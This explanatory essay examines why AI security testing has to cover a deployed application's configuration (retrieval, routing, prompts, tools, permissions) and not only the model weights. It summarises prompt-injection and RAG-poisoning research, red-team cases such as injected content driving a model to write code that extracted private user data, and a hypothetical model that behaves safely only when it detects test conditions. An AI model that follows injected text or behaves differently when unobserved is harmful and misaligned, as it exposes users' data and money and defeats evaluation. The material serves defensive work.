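# Testing the deployed configuration of AI applications, not only the model weights

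## The parts of a deployed AI application

An AI application is a program that calls a trained AI model to do part of its work. Common examples are chatbots, coding assistants and customer-support agents. Most of them use a large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text to produce new text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns during training, and deployment settings do not change them.

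Users interact with a model's weights only through other software. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM system as a set of software components around a model, such as a user interface, databases and modules that process input and output. The *configuration* is every setting outside the original weights that affects what the application does, including prompts, retrieval, context handling, routing, serving and permissions. The *production configuration* is the one used to handle real users' requests at a given time. It can change when the weights don't, sometimes without any action by the company running the application.

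### One request, step by step

*The Hidden Engineering Behind Every AI Product* (Lamidi, 2026) gives a sample prompt for an invented company, Acme Billing, whose support assistant is used as an example here. A customer signs in, writes that Acme charged her twice in March, and asks for the second payment back.

Signing in identifies a user to the application and determines which records it may show her. The application team writes those access rules, normally with identity tools from the cloud host (the company whose servers run the application). The rules help only if the user's identity is passed along with her request. An assistant that checks her password and then searches every customer's invoices has no real access control. *Securing the Agent* (2026) attributes part of this problem to newer interfaces that combine generation, retrieval, tools and stored conversations. These interfaces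 are designed for a single tenant, meaning one customer organisation per system, but businesses often put many on the same one.

A *router* decides which model or server handles a request. Microsoft offers one that is a trained language model. It reads each prompt and, in its default mode, picks the cheapest model within a small margin of the best, for example 1 to 2 percent. A cost-saving mode widens the margin to perhaps 5 or 6 percent, and a quality mode ignores price. If the chosen model is down, the router passes the request to another. Two customers with the same complaint may therefore get answers from different weights. Attackers can also try to influence the choice, as the section on routing describes.

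The application team chooses the mode and can restrict the router to a list of models, but the cloud host decides which models are available. In August 2026, InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reported that Microsoft had added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family to the pool and dropped four older models. Teams on default settings got the new pool without a deployment or a new version number, but teams that had listed their models did not get it. Application teams also use routing for their own changes. In a *canary release*, a team sends a small share of real traffic to a new version before releasing it to everyone, so the application temporarily has two production configurations.

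The next part is the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions, which the application places before the user's messages. Lamidi's sample instructs the assistant to use only the company's knowledge base and to admit when the answer is not there. Lamidi points out that if that one line is changed to ask for a best guess, the assistant may answer more questions but also invent more answers. The application team usually writes the system prompt, though a company that buys a finished assistant gets the vendor's.

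System prompts sometimes contain information they should not. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes a banking chatbot whose hidden instructions cover internal API routes and account-action rules, and recommends storing such instructions as protected files outside the prompt. That works for secrets and for rules that ordinary code can enforce, but not for instructions the model has to follow, because the model has to read them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends assuming that users can recover the prompt and keeping secrets out of it, which seems more practical.

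The assistant also needs Acme's current refund policy, which the application can supply through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). RAG means fetching documents relevant to a request and giving them to the model along with the request. The application first splits its documents into chunks and stores an embedding for each, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the application searches for chunks that are close to it in meaning, share its words, or both. *Top-k* is the number of chunks passed to the model for each request. Many systems add a *reranker*, a second model that reorders the retrieved chunks before the application keeps the best ones.

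Default retrieval settings differ even between tools from one supplier. OpenAI's *Retrieval* documentation lists defaults of 800-token chunks, each overlapping the next by 400 tokens, and up to 10 results per search, which the team can raise to 50. The team can also set a minimum relevance score, change the balance between meaning and keywords, or have the service rewrite the customer's question before searching. An older tool, scheduled for shutdown in August 2026 according to OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* documentation, put up to 20 chunks into the context by default. With full-sized chunks, Acme's application could receive up to 16,000 tokens of documents under the older tool's defaults, compared with 8,000 under the newer one's.

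Suppose Acme indexes old support tickets. Customers write tickets, so anyone with an account can add text that the search will find. *Poisoning* is planting false or malicious documents where the retriever will find them. *Prompt injection* is text in a message or document that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call it indirect when the text arrives through outside content such as a document, a web page or a tool result. A poisoned ticket might contain an injection or just state a refund policy that doesn't exist. Top-k, the score threshold and the reranker all affect whether the ticket reaches the model. OpenAI warns that searches can return content from a deleted file for a short period, so deleting the ticket may not help immediately.

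The customer's identity matters again during retrieval. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend applying access rules before the search, so that a document she isn't allowed to read doesn't affect her results.

The application then joins the system prompt, the retrieved chunks, the conversation so far and the new message into one text. This text must fit in the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. With Microsoft's router, a team can count only on the smallest context window in the pool of models, so, as InfoQ notes, adding a model with a smaller window lowers the limit for every request. Labels and delimiters separate instructions from documents, but they do not create a hard boundary, because the model reads all of the text as language.

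Long conversations can exceed the model's context window. *Compaction* replaces earlier parts of a session with a shorter summary, which can omit an important instruction. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the application can request a summary at any time, or the API can write one once the input passes a threshold. The team can keep the latest turns word for word and supply its own summarising prompt. Anthropic requires the automatic threshold to be at least 50,000 tokens and suggests that a team that sets its own schedule might compact after every fixed number of tickets.

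During generation, the server keeps a *KV cache* of intermediate results for text the model has already read, so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Other serving settings include how randomly the model chooses each token and whether the host runs a copy of the weights compressed by rounding their numbers (quantisation). Quantisation counts as configuration because it leaves the original weights unchanged. It may still matter for security. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write that the field has no reliable way to certify that a model's safety training survives quantisation. When a team calls a hosted model, the host or the model developer makes most of these choices, and the team may never learn about them.

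Input filters check for harmful or manipulative requests, and output filters check for text that should not reach the customer. Microsoft describes a platform-level safety system that filters the model's inputs and outputs, and an application-level one that inspects the assembled prompt and the traffic with plug-ins and data sources. Providers may offer some of these controls as options. If Acme loosens a filter because it blocks too many angry but honest complaints, Acme has changed its application's security without editing a prompt.

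To take an action, such as refunding a given invoice, the model makes a tool call, which is a structured request that ordinary software carries out. Many applications connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. The model reads the tools' descriptions as well as their results, and *MCP-DPT* (2026) cites tests in which malicious descriptions alone steered agents at high rates. The most important settings are permissions: which tools the assistant has, how large a refund it may make, and when a person must approve an action. The application team normally sets them, within limits that the deploying organisation has agreed to. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want ordinary code to enforce the permissions, so that the model can propose an action but cannot authorise it.

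Last, the application logs what happened. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose recording the model version, the identifiers of retrieved documents, tool arguments, policy decisions and human approvals along with the conversation. Without these, someone investigating a wrongful refund can't reconstruct the configuration that produced it. A version label may not be enough, because Microsoft adds models to the current version of its router without changing the version identifier. Each response includes the name of the model that generated it, so a team that keeps this field can tell which model the router chose.

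### Who controls which part

Control depends on how much a company buys ready-made. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), assigns accountability for each kind of text that reaches the model. The framework uses "customer" to mean the organisation buying the service, which here is Acme, not the person with the billing complaint.

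| Text reaching the model | Customer rents raw infrastructure | Customer builds on a managed platform | Customer buys a finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Tool-calling prompts | Customer | Agent-platform provider | Application developer |
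| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

The "Shared" entry for retrieved documents is awkward, because CoSAI also holds that every component should have exactly one accountable party. Outsiders' text enters the application through these documents.

CoSAI describes a case in which a prompt injection gets past a support chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility, the cloud host for isolation between tenants, the application developer for input checks and data access, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. All four could have tested their own part even if no one had tested the combination.

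### A deployment as a tuple

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write a deployment as a list of six elements:

$$S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)$$

*M* is the model or models, *C* is the pipeline that builds the prompt and context, *D* is the data the system can access, *T* is its tools and external interfaces, *A* is the authority delegated to it, and *H* is human oversight and incident response. For Acme, *D* includes help pages, tickets and invoices, and *T* includes the refund function. *A* might be the authority to issue refunds up to $50, and *H* might be the staff who approve larger ones.

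Suppose another company's assistant uses the same model, *M*, as Acme's but has no tools. If an attacker planted the same malicious ticket in both systems, the worst outcome at that company would be a misleading answer. At Acme, money could leave the company, even if the model behaved identically in both cases.

Configuration can also change the behaviour itself. A model's output depends on everything in its context, so if an assistant with a top-k of 20 retrieves a ticket that one with a top-k of 5 leaves out, the ticket can mislead only the first assistant. The argument from the tuple is mostly about exposure and consequences, and it is hard to dispute on those points. How much ordinary settings affect whether an attack works on the same weights is an empirical question.

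The tuple also has no element for serving settings or output filters, so anyone using it as a checklist should add them. Moia and colleagues instead describe deployments with a string of design choices, such as where the system runs, whether users share a model, where prompts come from and what resources it can reach. The values they allow for an agent in operation give 1,728 combinations, none of which includes top-k or the wording of a system prompt.

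### Attack surface

The *attack surface* of a system is the set of points where an attacker can put something in, alter something or take something out. The attack surface of a bare model that answers typed questions is little more than the prompt. For Acme's assistant, it also includes the ticket archive, the tool descriptions, the stored conversation and the software that connects them.

*COPEX* (2026), a benchmark for applications that use MCP, separates four places where an attack can enter: the model or agent, the client software that assembles the context, the server or tool, and the transport between them. An attacker who tampers with the client may cause a leak without involving the model. COPEX records such a leak but does not count it as a weakness of the model. Testers need to make the same distinction to know what to fix. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language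 Models* (2026) draws the system as a chain from user interface to output, and argues that an evaluation has to cover every link and how the links affect each other.

The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that getting unsafe text out of a chatbot is not equivalent to getting an agent to send an unauthorised email, so equal ASRs for different goals can represent very different dangers. An ASR means little without the attacker's access, the asset at risk and the test for success.

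### Security failures and reliability failures

In a security failure, an attacker gains something, such as data, money or control of an account. In a reliability failure, the system makes a mistake that nobody tried to cause. CoSAI's example of a reliability failure is Air Canada's chatbot, which contradicted the airline's bereavement policy without any manipulation by the customer. Air Canada had to pay the customer $812.02. CoSAI's example of a security failure is a car dealership's chatbot, which a customer talked into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, though the customer gained only an agreement in a chat window.

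Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, reports a more serious security failure. Attackers used a VPN to appear to be in an Instagram account owner's region, then asked Meta's support assistant to change the account's email address, which took no clever wording. With the new address, they could pass two-factor authentication and take over the account. The fault seems to be in the authority part of the tuple, because the assistant could change an account's email address for someone who had not proved they owned it.

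One weakness can cause both kinds of failure. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as something an attacker can exploit or a user can trigger by accident. For example, if Acme's prompt includes an instruction to give a best guess, the model may invent a refund policy when an honest customer asks a question, and a dishonest customer may try to make it do so.

The two need different tests, however. Suppose ordinary customers trigger a wrongful refund once in a thousand conversations. Acme can treat that as an error rate and budget for it. An attacker who learns of it can try a thousand times, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. The real chance is probably higher, because an attacker can take whichever wording came closest and vary it.

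## What a test of the weights can and cannot show

Nobody can test a set of weights on its own, because getting an answer from a model requires a prompt, a context, sampling settings and a server, even if the prompt is a single question and the rest are the host's defaults. A result such as "the model followed 4 percent of injected instructions" therefore describes the weights under one configuration, and it may not apply to Acme's refund assistant, which has its own.

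### The transfer argument

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as a function:

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

*M* is the weights. *S* is the scaffolding, meaning the prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools around the model. *C* is the deployment context, such as who the users are, what they are trying to do and who oversees the system. (*S* and *C* had other meanings in the six-part tuple above.)

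Suppose a developer tests model $M$ with scaffolding $S_0$ in context $C_0$, and Acme runs the same model with $S_1$ in $C_1$. The developer has observed the behaviour $f(M, S_0, C_0)$, but Acme needs to know $f(M, S_1, C_1)$. The two are close only if the differences in scaffolding and context have little effect on that behaviour. Studying $M$ more closely can't show that the effect is small, because $M$ is the same in both settings, so anyone who applies the developer's result to Acme is assuming it.

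Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with two imagined medical assistants that share a model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first reply. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone could not reveal this difference in behavior.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how large an effect a given change has. It applies equally to the colour of the chat window, which presumably affects nothing, so somebody has to test a change to find out whether it matters.

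In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first with direct calls and then inside each of three common scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras set a margin of 2 percentage points in advance and checked whether the data ruled out a larger average effect. This is stricter than checking whether a difference showed up, because a small study can miss a real difference.

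Two scaffolds passed, each lowering the average safety score by 0.8 points. In one, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the other, the same model is given a different prompt and criticises the first answer. A scaffold that splits a task into parts, has the model work on each separately and merges the results lowered the score by 7.3 points.

The transfer assumption held on average for two scaffolds and failed for one. None of the benchmarks involved an attacker, so these figures can't be assumed to apply to prompt injection. The 7.3-point drop may be partly due to the test format. The splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options before the model worked on the parts, and Gringras found that changing only the question format and its associated scoring moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. The drop might not be the same in an application that doesn't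 use multiple-choice questions.

### The case for testing the system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where it will run. In one of their examples, phishing, the email itself is ordinary and the harm lies in the linked page or attachment, which the model never sees. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners. They want *red teaming* (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to serve mainly as early warning of what attackers can now do.

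The essay's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It mainly concerns misuse by the user, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies "less strongly" to adversarial inputs such as prompt injection. They accept that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful in any context, and they still see some use in red teaming models. The phishing example is also a poor match for Acme's problem, because when a poisoned ticket reaches Acme's assistant, the hostile text is in the context and a better model could in principle detect it. But even a better model can't determine whether a customer is entitled to see an invoice unless the application provides that information.

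In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI distinguish a model from a product (an application with a particular use) and from a system (the product plus its monitoring, staff, users and surroundings). Because tools can make a safe model dangerous, they want red teams to attack the whole product, including retrieval and plug-ins. They also point out that operators have system-level defences that training can't supply, such as monitoring a whole conversation, banning an abusive user or patching a newly discovered vulnerability.

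*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team up to October 2024. According to the paper, applications built on the same model may be vulnerable to very different attacks. An attack that works on the bare model may fail in the product, and testers who ignore filters, databases and cloud resources will probably miss weaknesses that attackers could use.

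In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover an application's internal Python functions. They then used an injection in outside content to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this attack, because the functions belonged to the application. These case studies come from one company, so they show that such gaps occur but not how often.

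*RADE* (2026) gives another example of a component that passes its own test while the system fails. Its router accurately predicts which model people will prefer on average but still sends the most dangerous requests to the cheap model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that attackers don't care whether the weakest link involves AI.

### Exposure and susceptibility

For attacks that arrive through retrieved text, a simple formula shows where configuration comes in. The poisoned ticket has to reach the model, and the model then has to follow it:

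$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{follow} \mid \text{reach})$$

The first factor is *exposure* and the second is *susceptibility*. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which introduced a widely used poisoning attack, states the same two requirements as a retrieval condition and a generation condition, and says that earlier attacks had weaker results because they were not designed to meet both.

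Suppose Acme's search passes the poisoned ticket to the model in 90 percent of the relevant conversations, and the model follows it 40 percent of the time. The attack success rate is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Acme then adds a reranker, and the ticket gets through only half the time. The rate falls to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, although the model is the same. A test that pastes the hostile text straight into the context measures only how often the model follows it, which is 40 percent in both cases.

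In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), Yin, Wang and colleagues measured both factors in a simulated shopping assistant. Their attacker edits a product page to make the assistant recommend the product. Earlier researchers had assumed that the edited page reaches the model. Yin and colleagues first placed the page by hand among ten candidates for a reranker, then repeated the attack with the page back in the index, where the search might or might not find it. In both versions, the reranker passed five pages to the same model, Qwen3-8B, which recommended three products.

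One of the attacks, TAP, uses a second language model to refine the attacker's wording. With a keyword search, the share of TAP pages that reached the model (exposure) fell from 59.5 percent in the hand-placed version to 40.5 percent in the real search, and the success rate fell from 57.0 to 39.5 percent. Susceptibility, which is success divided by exposure, was about 96 percent in the hand-placed version and 98 percent in the real search, so nearly all of the drop in success came from lower exposure.

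For a cruder attack that tells the model to follow the attacker's instructions, the same division gives 63 and 77 percent. The difference could be chance, since only 31 of 200 edited pages reached the model in the real search. The pages that reach the model in a real search may also be ones it would recommend anyway. The measure of success is also loose, because a model that picked three of five products at random would name the attacker's 60 percent of the time.

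The formula fails when susceptibility isn't a single number. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted false passages for 100 questions and gave the top five search results to a small Llama model. The attacker's claim appeared in 60 answers with one planted passage per question and in 96 with five. Part of the reason is probably that a single false passage sits beside four clean ones that may contradict it, while five can fill the whole context. In all 96 cases, at least one of the five planted passages was enough without the other four.

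The exact version of the formula adds up every context *c* that the application might assemble:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{success} \mid c)$$

The two-factor formula is the special case in which every context containing hostile text carries the same risk and every other context carries none. Neither assumption is safe. In Dahal and Xiong's experiment, 17 of the 100 answers contained the attacker's claim before anyone had planted hostile text.

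The prompt affects susceptibility too. Dahal and Xiong kept the retrieved passages fixed, with one planted passage per question, and added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. According to an LLM judge, the share of answers that endorsed the false claim *rose* from 35 to 61 percent. This result comes from one wording on one small model, and the judge was far from perfect. In a check of 95 answers, it was undecided on 26 and agreed with human reviewers on 64 of the other 69. Still, the increase is large enough to suggest that a susceptibility figure describes a model together with its prompt, not the weights alone.

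A tester who can't predict the success rate in deployment may not be able to find an upper limit on it either, even by pasting the hostile text into the context so that exposure is at its maximum of 1. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that current practice, which relies heavily on querying models before release, implicitly treats test results as an upper limit on deployment risk. It gives an extreme counterexample, a model that acts safely unless it detects features that are rare in tests and common in deployment.

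The limit can also fail in simpler ways. A worst case measured with one planted passage does not cover an attack that plants five. Yin and colleagues also found an attack that did better in the real search (48.0 percent) than when they placed the page by hand (44.5 percent), because its text repeats the customer's query and so ranks higher.

### Is a configuration fault "independent of the model"?

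It is tempting to call a configuration fault "independent of the model". How accurate that is depends on the fault.

The assistant described earlier searches every customer's invoices because access control is missing. If it shows a customer someone else's invoice, the model has made no error, because it answered from the document it received. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that retrieval can leak private data even if the model is safe, and that defences against leaking memorised training data don't prevent this. If Acme stored finished answers in a shared cache and looked them up by question alone, one customer could receive another's answer without the model running at all.

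Bullwinkel and colleagues report that a video-processing AI service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program, so an attacker could upload a crafted file and potentially reach internal resources. They also cite an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot in which an eavesdropper reconstructed encrypted replies from the lengths of the tokens. A test of the weights wouldn't find faults like these, or a faulty access check that lets one customer retrieve another's invoice. A cautious model might sometimes decline to read out the invoice, but changing the model wouldn't repair the access check.

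A top-k high enough to let a poisoned ticket reach the model is different, because the ticket does harm only if the model follows it. Bullwinkel and colleagues class such injections as a weakness of the model. In the invented example, the reranker cut the attack's success rate by 16 percentage points. If Acme used a more resistant model that followed the ticket only 5 percent of the time, the same reranker would cut the rate from 4.5 to 2.5 percent, or 2 points. The proportional cut is 44 percent in both cases, so the reranker's effect is "independent of the model" as a ratio, as long as the simple formula holds, but not in percentage points. If the model never followed such text, the top-k setting wouldn't matter for this attack.

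Some settings help one model and harm another. In Gringras's experiment, the task-splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for resisting sycophancy by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8 on the same questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues found a milder example in 180 transcripts from three models. A prompt designed to make the model help users check its answers raised one model's score to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's. Neither experiment involved attacks, but a setting's effect on resistance to attacks may also vary by model. A team therefore has to test the model and the setting together, and test again after changing either.

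Rerunning an attack with a second model helps show whether the fault is in the model or the application. If Acme's assistant leaks the same invoice with both models, the fault is probably in the application. If the success rate changes a lot, the model is at least part of the problem.

### The case for testing the model

A developer can test a model once, and thousands of application teams can use the result. A test of Acme's configuration is of little use to other companies, and it may be out of date as soon as Acme edits its prompt. Although Bullwinkel and colleagues emphasize whole systems, they say that benchmarks make it easy to compare models on common data and that red teaming takes much more human effort. It also makes sense to look for general flaws in the model before anyone builds on it. Wang and colleagues note that a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safety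 training of many models, can leave numerous products vulnerable at once.

Developers also can't know what deployers will do. Prompts, documents and tools are often private, they change, and they combine into more configurations than anyone could run. Developers could not follow a rule that required them to test every deployment before release, however the law divides the duties. Open weights, which anyone can download and run, have no fixed deployment. Users can train the guardrails away, which is why Wang and colleagues call such models harder to red team. At release, the weights are the only thing all future applications share. A developer can test those, and can also test how easily further training removes their safeguards.

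Making the model more robust also helps. In the invented example, cutting susceptibility from 0.4 to 0.05 without adding a reranker gives 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, far better than the 0.20 achieved with the reranker. Every application that uses the model gets a similar benefit, including the many whose teams will never run a security test. Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

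System tests can also miss weaknesses, because a strong safeguard can hide a weak one. If Acme's input filter stops every injection in the test, Acme learns nothing about whether the model itself would resist them. In Dahal and Xiong's experiment, a detector that looked for odd patterns in search scores caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks with one planted passage and none of the 96 with five. A team that had tested only with one passage would have thought itself almost fully protected, even though the model behind the detector was vulnerable. Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards separately as well as together for this reason.

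Gringras's data also provide some support. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 15.1 percent for the choice of benchmark. But scaffolds can explain little of the total variation and still have large effects in particular cases, and the same data include the 35.6-point gap between Opus and Llama.

These are good reasons to test models and to choose a robust one, but weaker reasons for Acme to skip its own tests, because a model result is useful to Acme only to the extent that it holds in Acme's deployed configuration. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats system-level and model-level red teaming as complementary, which seems right. The remaining disagreement is over how far a team can rely on model results when it can't test everything.

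### What each side would have to show

Someone who wants to rely on a model test should say which range of settings it covers, for example any top-k from 5 to 20. They should set a margin in advance and show that attack success stays within it for each model separately, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If they claim only an upper limit on attack success, they have to let the attacker plant several passages and tailor them to the search.

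To show that configuration tests are necessary, an evaluator has to hold the weights and the attacks fixed, change a setting that real teams change, and find an effect larger than the variation between repeated runs. The attacks have to stay fixed because their success rate depends on which ones the red team tries. Wang and colleagues point out that a red team that tries one jailbreak, succeeds and stops will report a 100 percent success rate, while one that also tries 99 attacks that fail will report 1 percent for the same model.

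The effect also has to hold under a different scoring method. Dahal and Xiong tested a defence called TrustRAG and counted 60 out of 100 answers containing the attacker's claim, both with and without the defence. When an LLM judge counted only answers that endorsed the claim, the defence reduced the number from 35 to 11. Many of the defended answers had mentioned the claim in order to question or reject it.

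Finally, configuration tests have to find faults that a model test plus an ordinary software security review would miss. A missing access check is a weak example, since a reviewer can find it without knowing anything about AI. Microsoft's attack through the Python functions is a better one, because it needed both a model that followed injected text and an application that ran the resulting code.

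## Experiments on retrieval settings

Retrieval is a good place to measure the effects of settings because researchers can change how an application searches its documents while keeping the model and the planted documents the same. One such experiment covers 432 configurations.

### How a retriever scores passages

*Keyword search* ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for each word *t* of the question *q*:

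$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t \in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{n_{t,d}\,(a+1)}{n_{t,d}+a\,(1-b+b\,|d|/L)}$$

Here $n_{t,d}$ is the number of times the word appears in passage *d*, |*d*| is the passage's length, *L* is the average length, and *a* and *b* are constants. IDF (inverse document frequency) is higher for rare words, so a match on "chargeback" counts for more than a match on "payment". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. If an Acme customer writes "charged twice", keyword search may miss a help page that uses only the phrase "duplicate payment".

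*Dense retrieval* can find that page, because it compares embeddings. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, write the score as

$$S(q,d)=\text{Sim}(f_Q(q),\,f_T(d))$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ turn the question and the passage into vectors, and Sim is usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors or their dot product.

*Hybrid retrieval* merges two rankings. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method that scores each passage 1/(60 + rank) in each list and adds the two scores. A passage that comes third in both lists (0.0317) ranks just above one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other (0.0307).

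Before a *graph retrieval* search, software extracts people, products and other entities from the documents and links the related ones. The search follows these links between documents, so it can find a passage that looks nothing like the question.

The first three methods favor passages that resemble the question, so an attacker can exploit them by imitating it. Sung and colleagues planted five passages for each of 623 test questions, each containing the question itself, and checked whether any reached the top 10. On a set of scientific claims, at least one always did, whether the search used keywords, vectors or both. On a medical set, the rate was 88 percent for keyword search, 91 percent for the hybrid and 99 percent for a modern dense retriever. For long questions, the hybrid search retrieved passages containing just four randomly chosen words from the question 89.5 percent of the time.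 These figures measure only whether planted passages were retrieved, since no model wrote any answers.

### Chunks, cut-offs and rerankers

Chunk size determines how much text the retriever scores as one unit. A large chunk keeps a claim together with its context, while a small one can split a long planted document into pieces that no longer convey its argument. Overlap repeats the end of one chunk at the start of the next, so a sentence on the boundary appears whole in at least one of them. It can also give a planted sentence two chances to be retrieved.

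Systems with a reranker have two cut-offs. The retriever fetches perhaps 100 candidates, and the reranker keeps the best few, the top-k, to pass to the model. A dense retriever encodes the question and each passage separately, while a typical reranker processes them together. This joint processing takes longer but makes the reranker better at identifying passages that repeat the question's wording but aren't relevant to it.

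A similarity threshold drops passages that score too low, even if that leaves fewer than *k*. It probably does little against poisoning, because planted passages tend to score high. Sung and colleagues tested the reverse rule, which rejects passages that contain too many of the question's words. A 95 percent limit removed the passages that quoted the whole question. They point out that the rule was matched to the attack and that stricter limits can also remove the most relevant legitimate passages. A reranker designed to make the results more varied did not reduce exposure.

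### Filtering by permission before or after the search

An access filter removes chunks that the user isn't allowed to read. Suppose Acme's search returns the 10 best chunks for a customer's question about double charges, and 7 of them come from other customers' tickets. If the filter runs after the search, it removes those 7 and the model gets 3 chunks. If the filter runs before the search, the search covers only chunks this customer may read, and the model gets the 10 best of them.

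The order of filtering and retrieval also affects security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes filtering after retrieval as the easiest method to build and the weakest, because the forbidden text has already left the database and one faulty filter is enough to let it through. The two alternatives are to store access attributes with each chunk and filter on them during the query, or to keep a separate index for each group of users. Stored attributes must be updated on every affected chunk when policies change, while separate indexes duplicate shared documents. In the book's example, an insurance claims office filters on attributes, checks again after retrieval, and keeps a separate index for the most sensitive files.

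Published results on filtering after retrieval appear to conflict. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites a test in which this method exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 percent of queries. In another test the survey cites, enforcing permissions inside the database cut leakage between tenants from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries. But *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which tested an assistant's stored memories, found that a filter after retrieval kept every forbidden item from the model, while a search with no filter put forbidden items into 82 percent of contexts. The two results would be consistent if the 86.1 percent counts what the database returned before the filter ran, as it may. The filter in the memory study also lost no useful results, but only eight distracting items competed for its 20 places, and Acme's archive would hold far more.

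Some systems check permissions during the search. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) presents an algorithm that moves between neighbouring vectors, using forbidden ones to choose its path but never returning them. In graph retrieval, a permitted document may link to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks authorisation at every hop.

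The access filter can also limit poisoning. If it runs before the search, so that each customer's searches cover only Acme's help pages and that customer's own tickets, a poisoned ticket can mislead only the person who wrote it. If it runs after the search, the ticket still can't reach another customer's context, but an attacker who files enough tickets about double charges could fill the top 10 results and crowd out the help page. Neither arrangement protects against poisoning in documents that everyone may read, such as posts on a public forum.

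### The 432-configuration experiment

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested every combination of seven factors:

| Factor | Values tested | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | HotpotQA, MS MARCO | 2 |
| Retriever | Keyword (BM25), dense (BGE), graph | 3 |
| Top-k | 2, 3, 5 | 3 |
| Databases | One, poisoned; two, one poisoned; two, both poisoned | 3 |
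| Chunk size | 512 or 768 tokens | 2 |
| Chunk overlap | 64 or 100 tokens | 2 |
| Generator | Llama 4 Scout, gpt-oss-120b | 2 |

Multiplying the last column gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432. The generator is the model that writes the answer. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, while MS MARCO questions come from real web searches. Pereira and colleagues picked 100 pairs of similar questions, one from each dataset. For each question, a language model wrote an encyclopedia-style passage that asserted a wrong answer and repeated the question's key terms.

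Three metrics describe retrieval. *Poison@k* records whether a planted passage is among the *k* passages retrieved, *poison rank* is its position, and *score margin* is the difference in score between the highest-scoring planted passage and the highest-scoring clean one. The other three metrics measure how often the system abstains, answers correctly, or gives the attacker's answer (the attack success rate, or ASR).

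Pereira and colleagues then fitted a linear regression to each metric and listed the five largest coefficients. The table gives them for four of the metrics, with a dash where a factor didn't make the top five. Neither chunk setting appears in any of the lists.

| Change | Poison@k | Abstention | Correct | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k from 2 to 3 | +0.042 | −0.039 | – | – |
| Top-k from 2 to 5 | +0.092 | −0.054 | – | – |
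| Keyword to dense | −0.040 | −0.025 | +0.098 | −0.073 |
| Keyword to graph | −0.170 | +0.078 | +0.065 | −0.143 |
| HotpotQA to MS MARCO | −0.103 | – | – | – |
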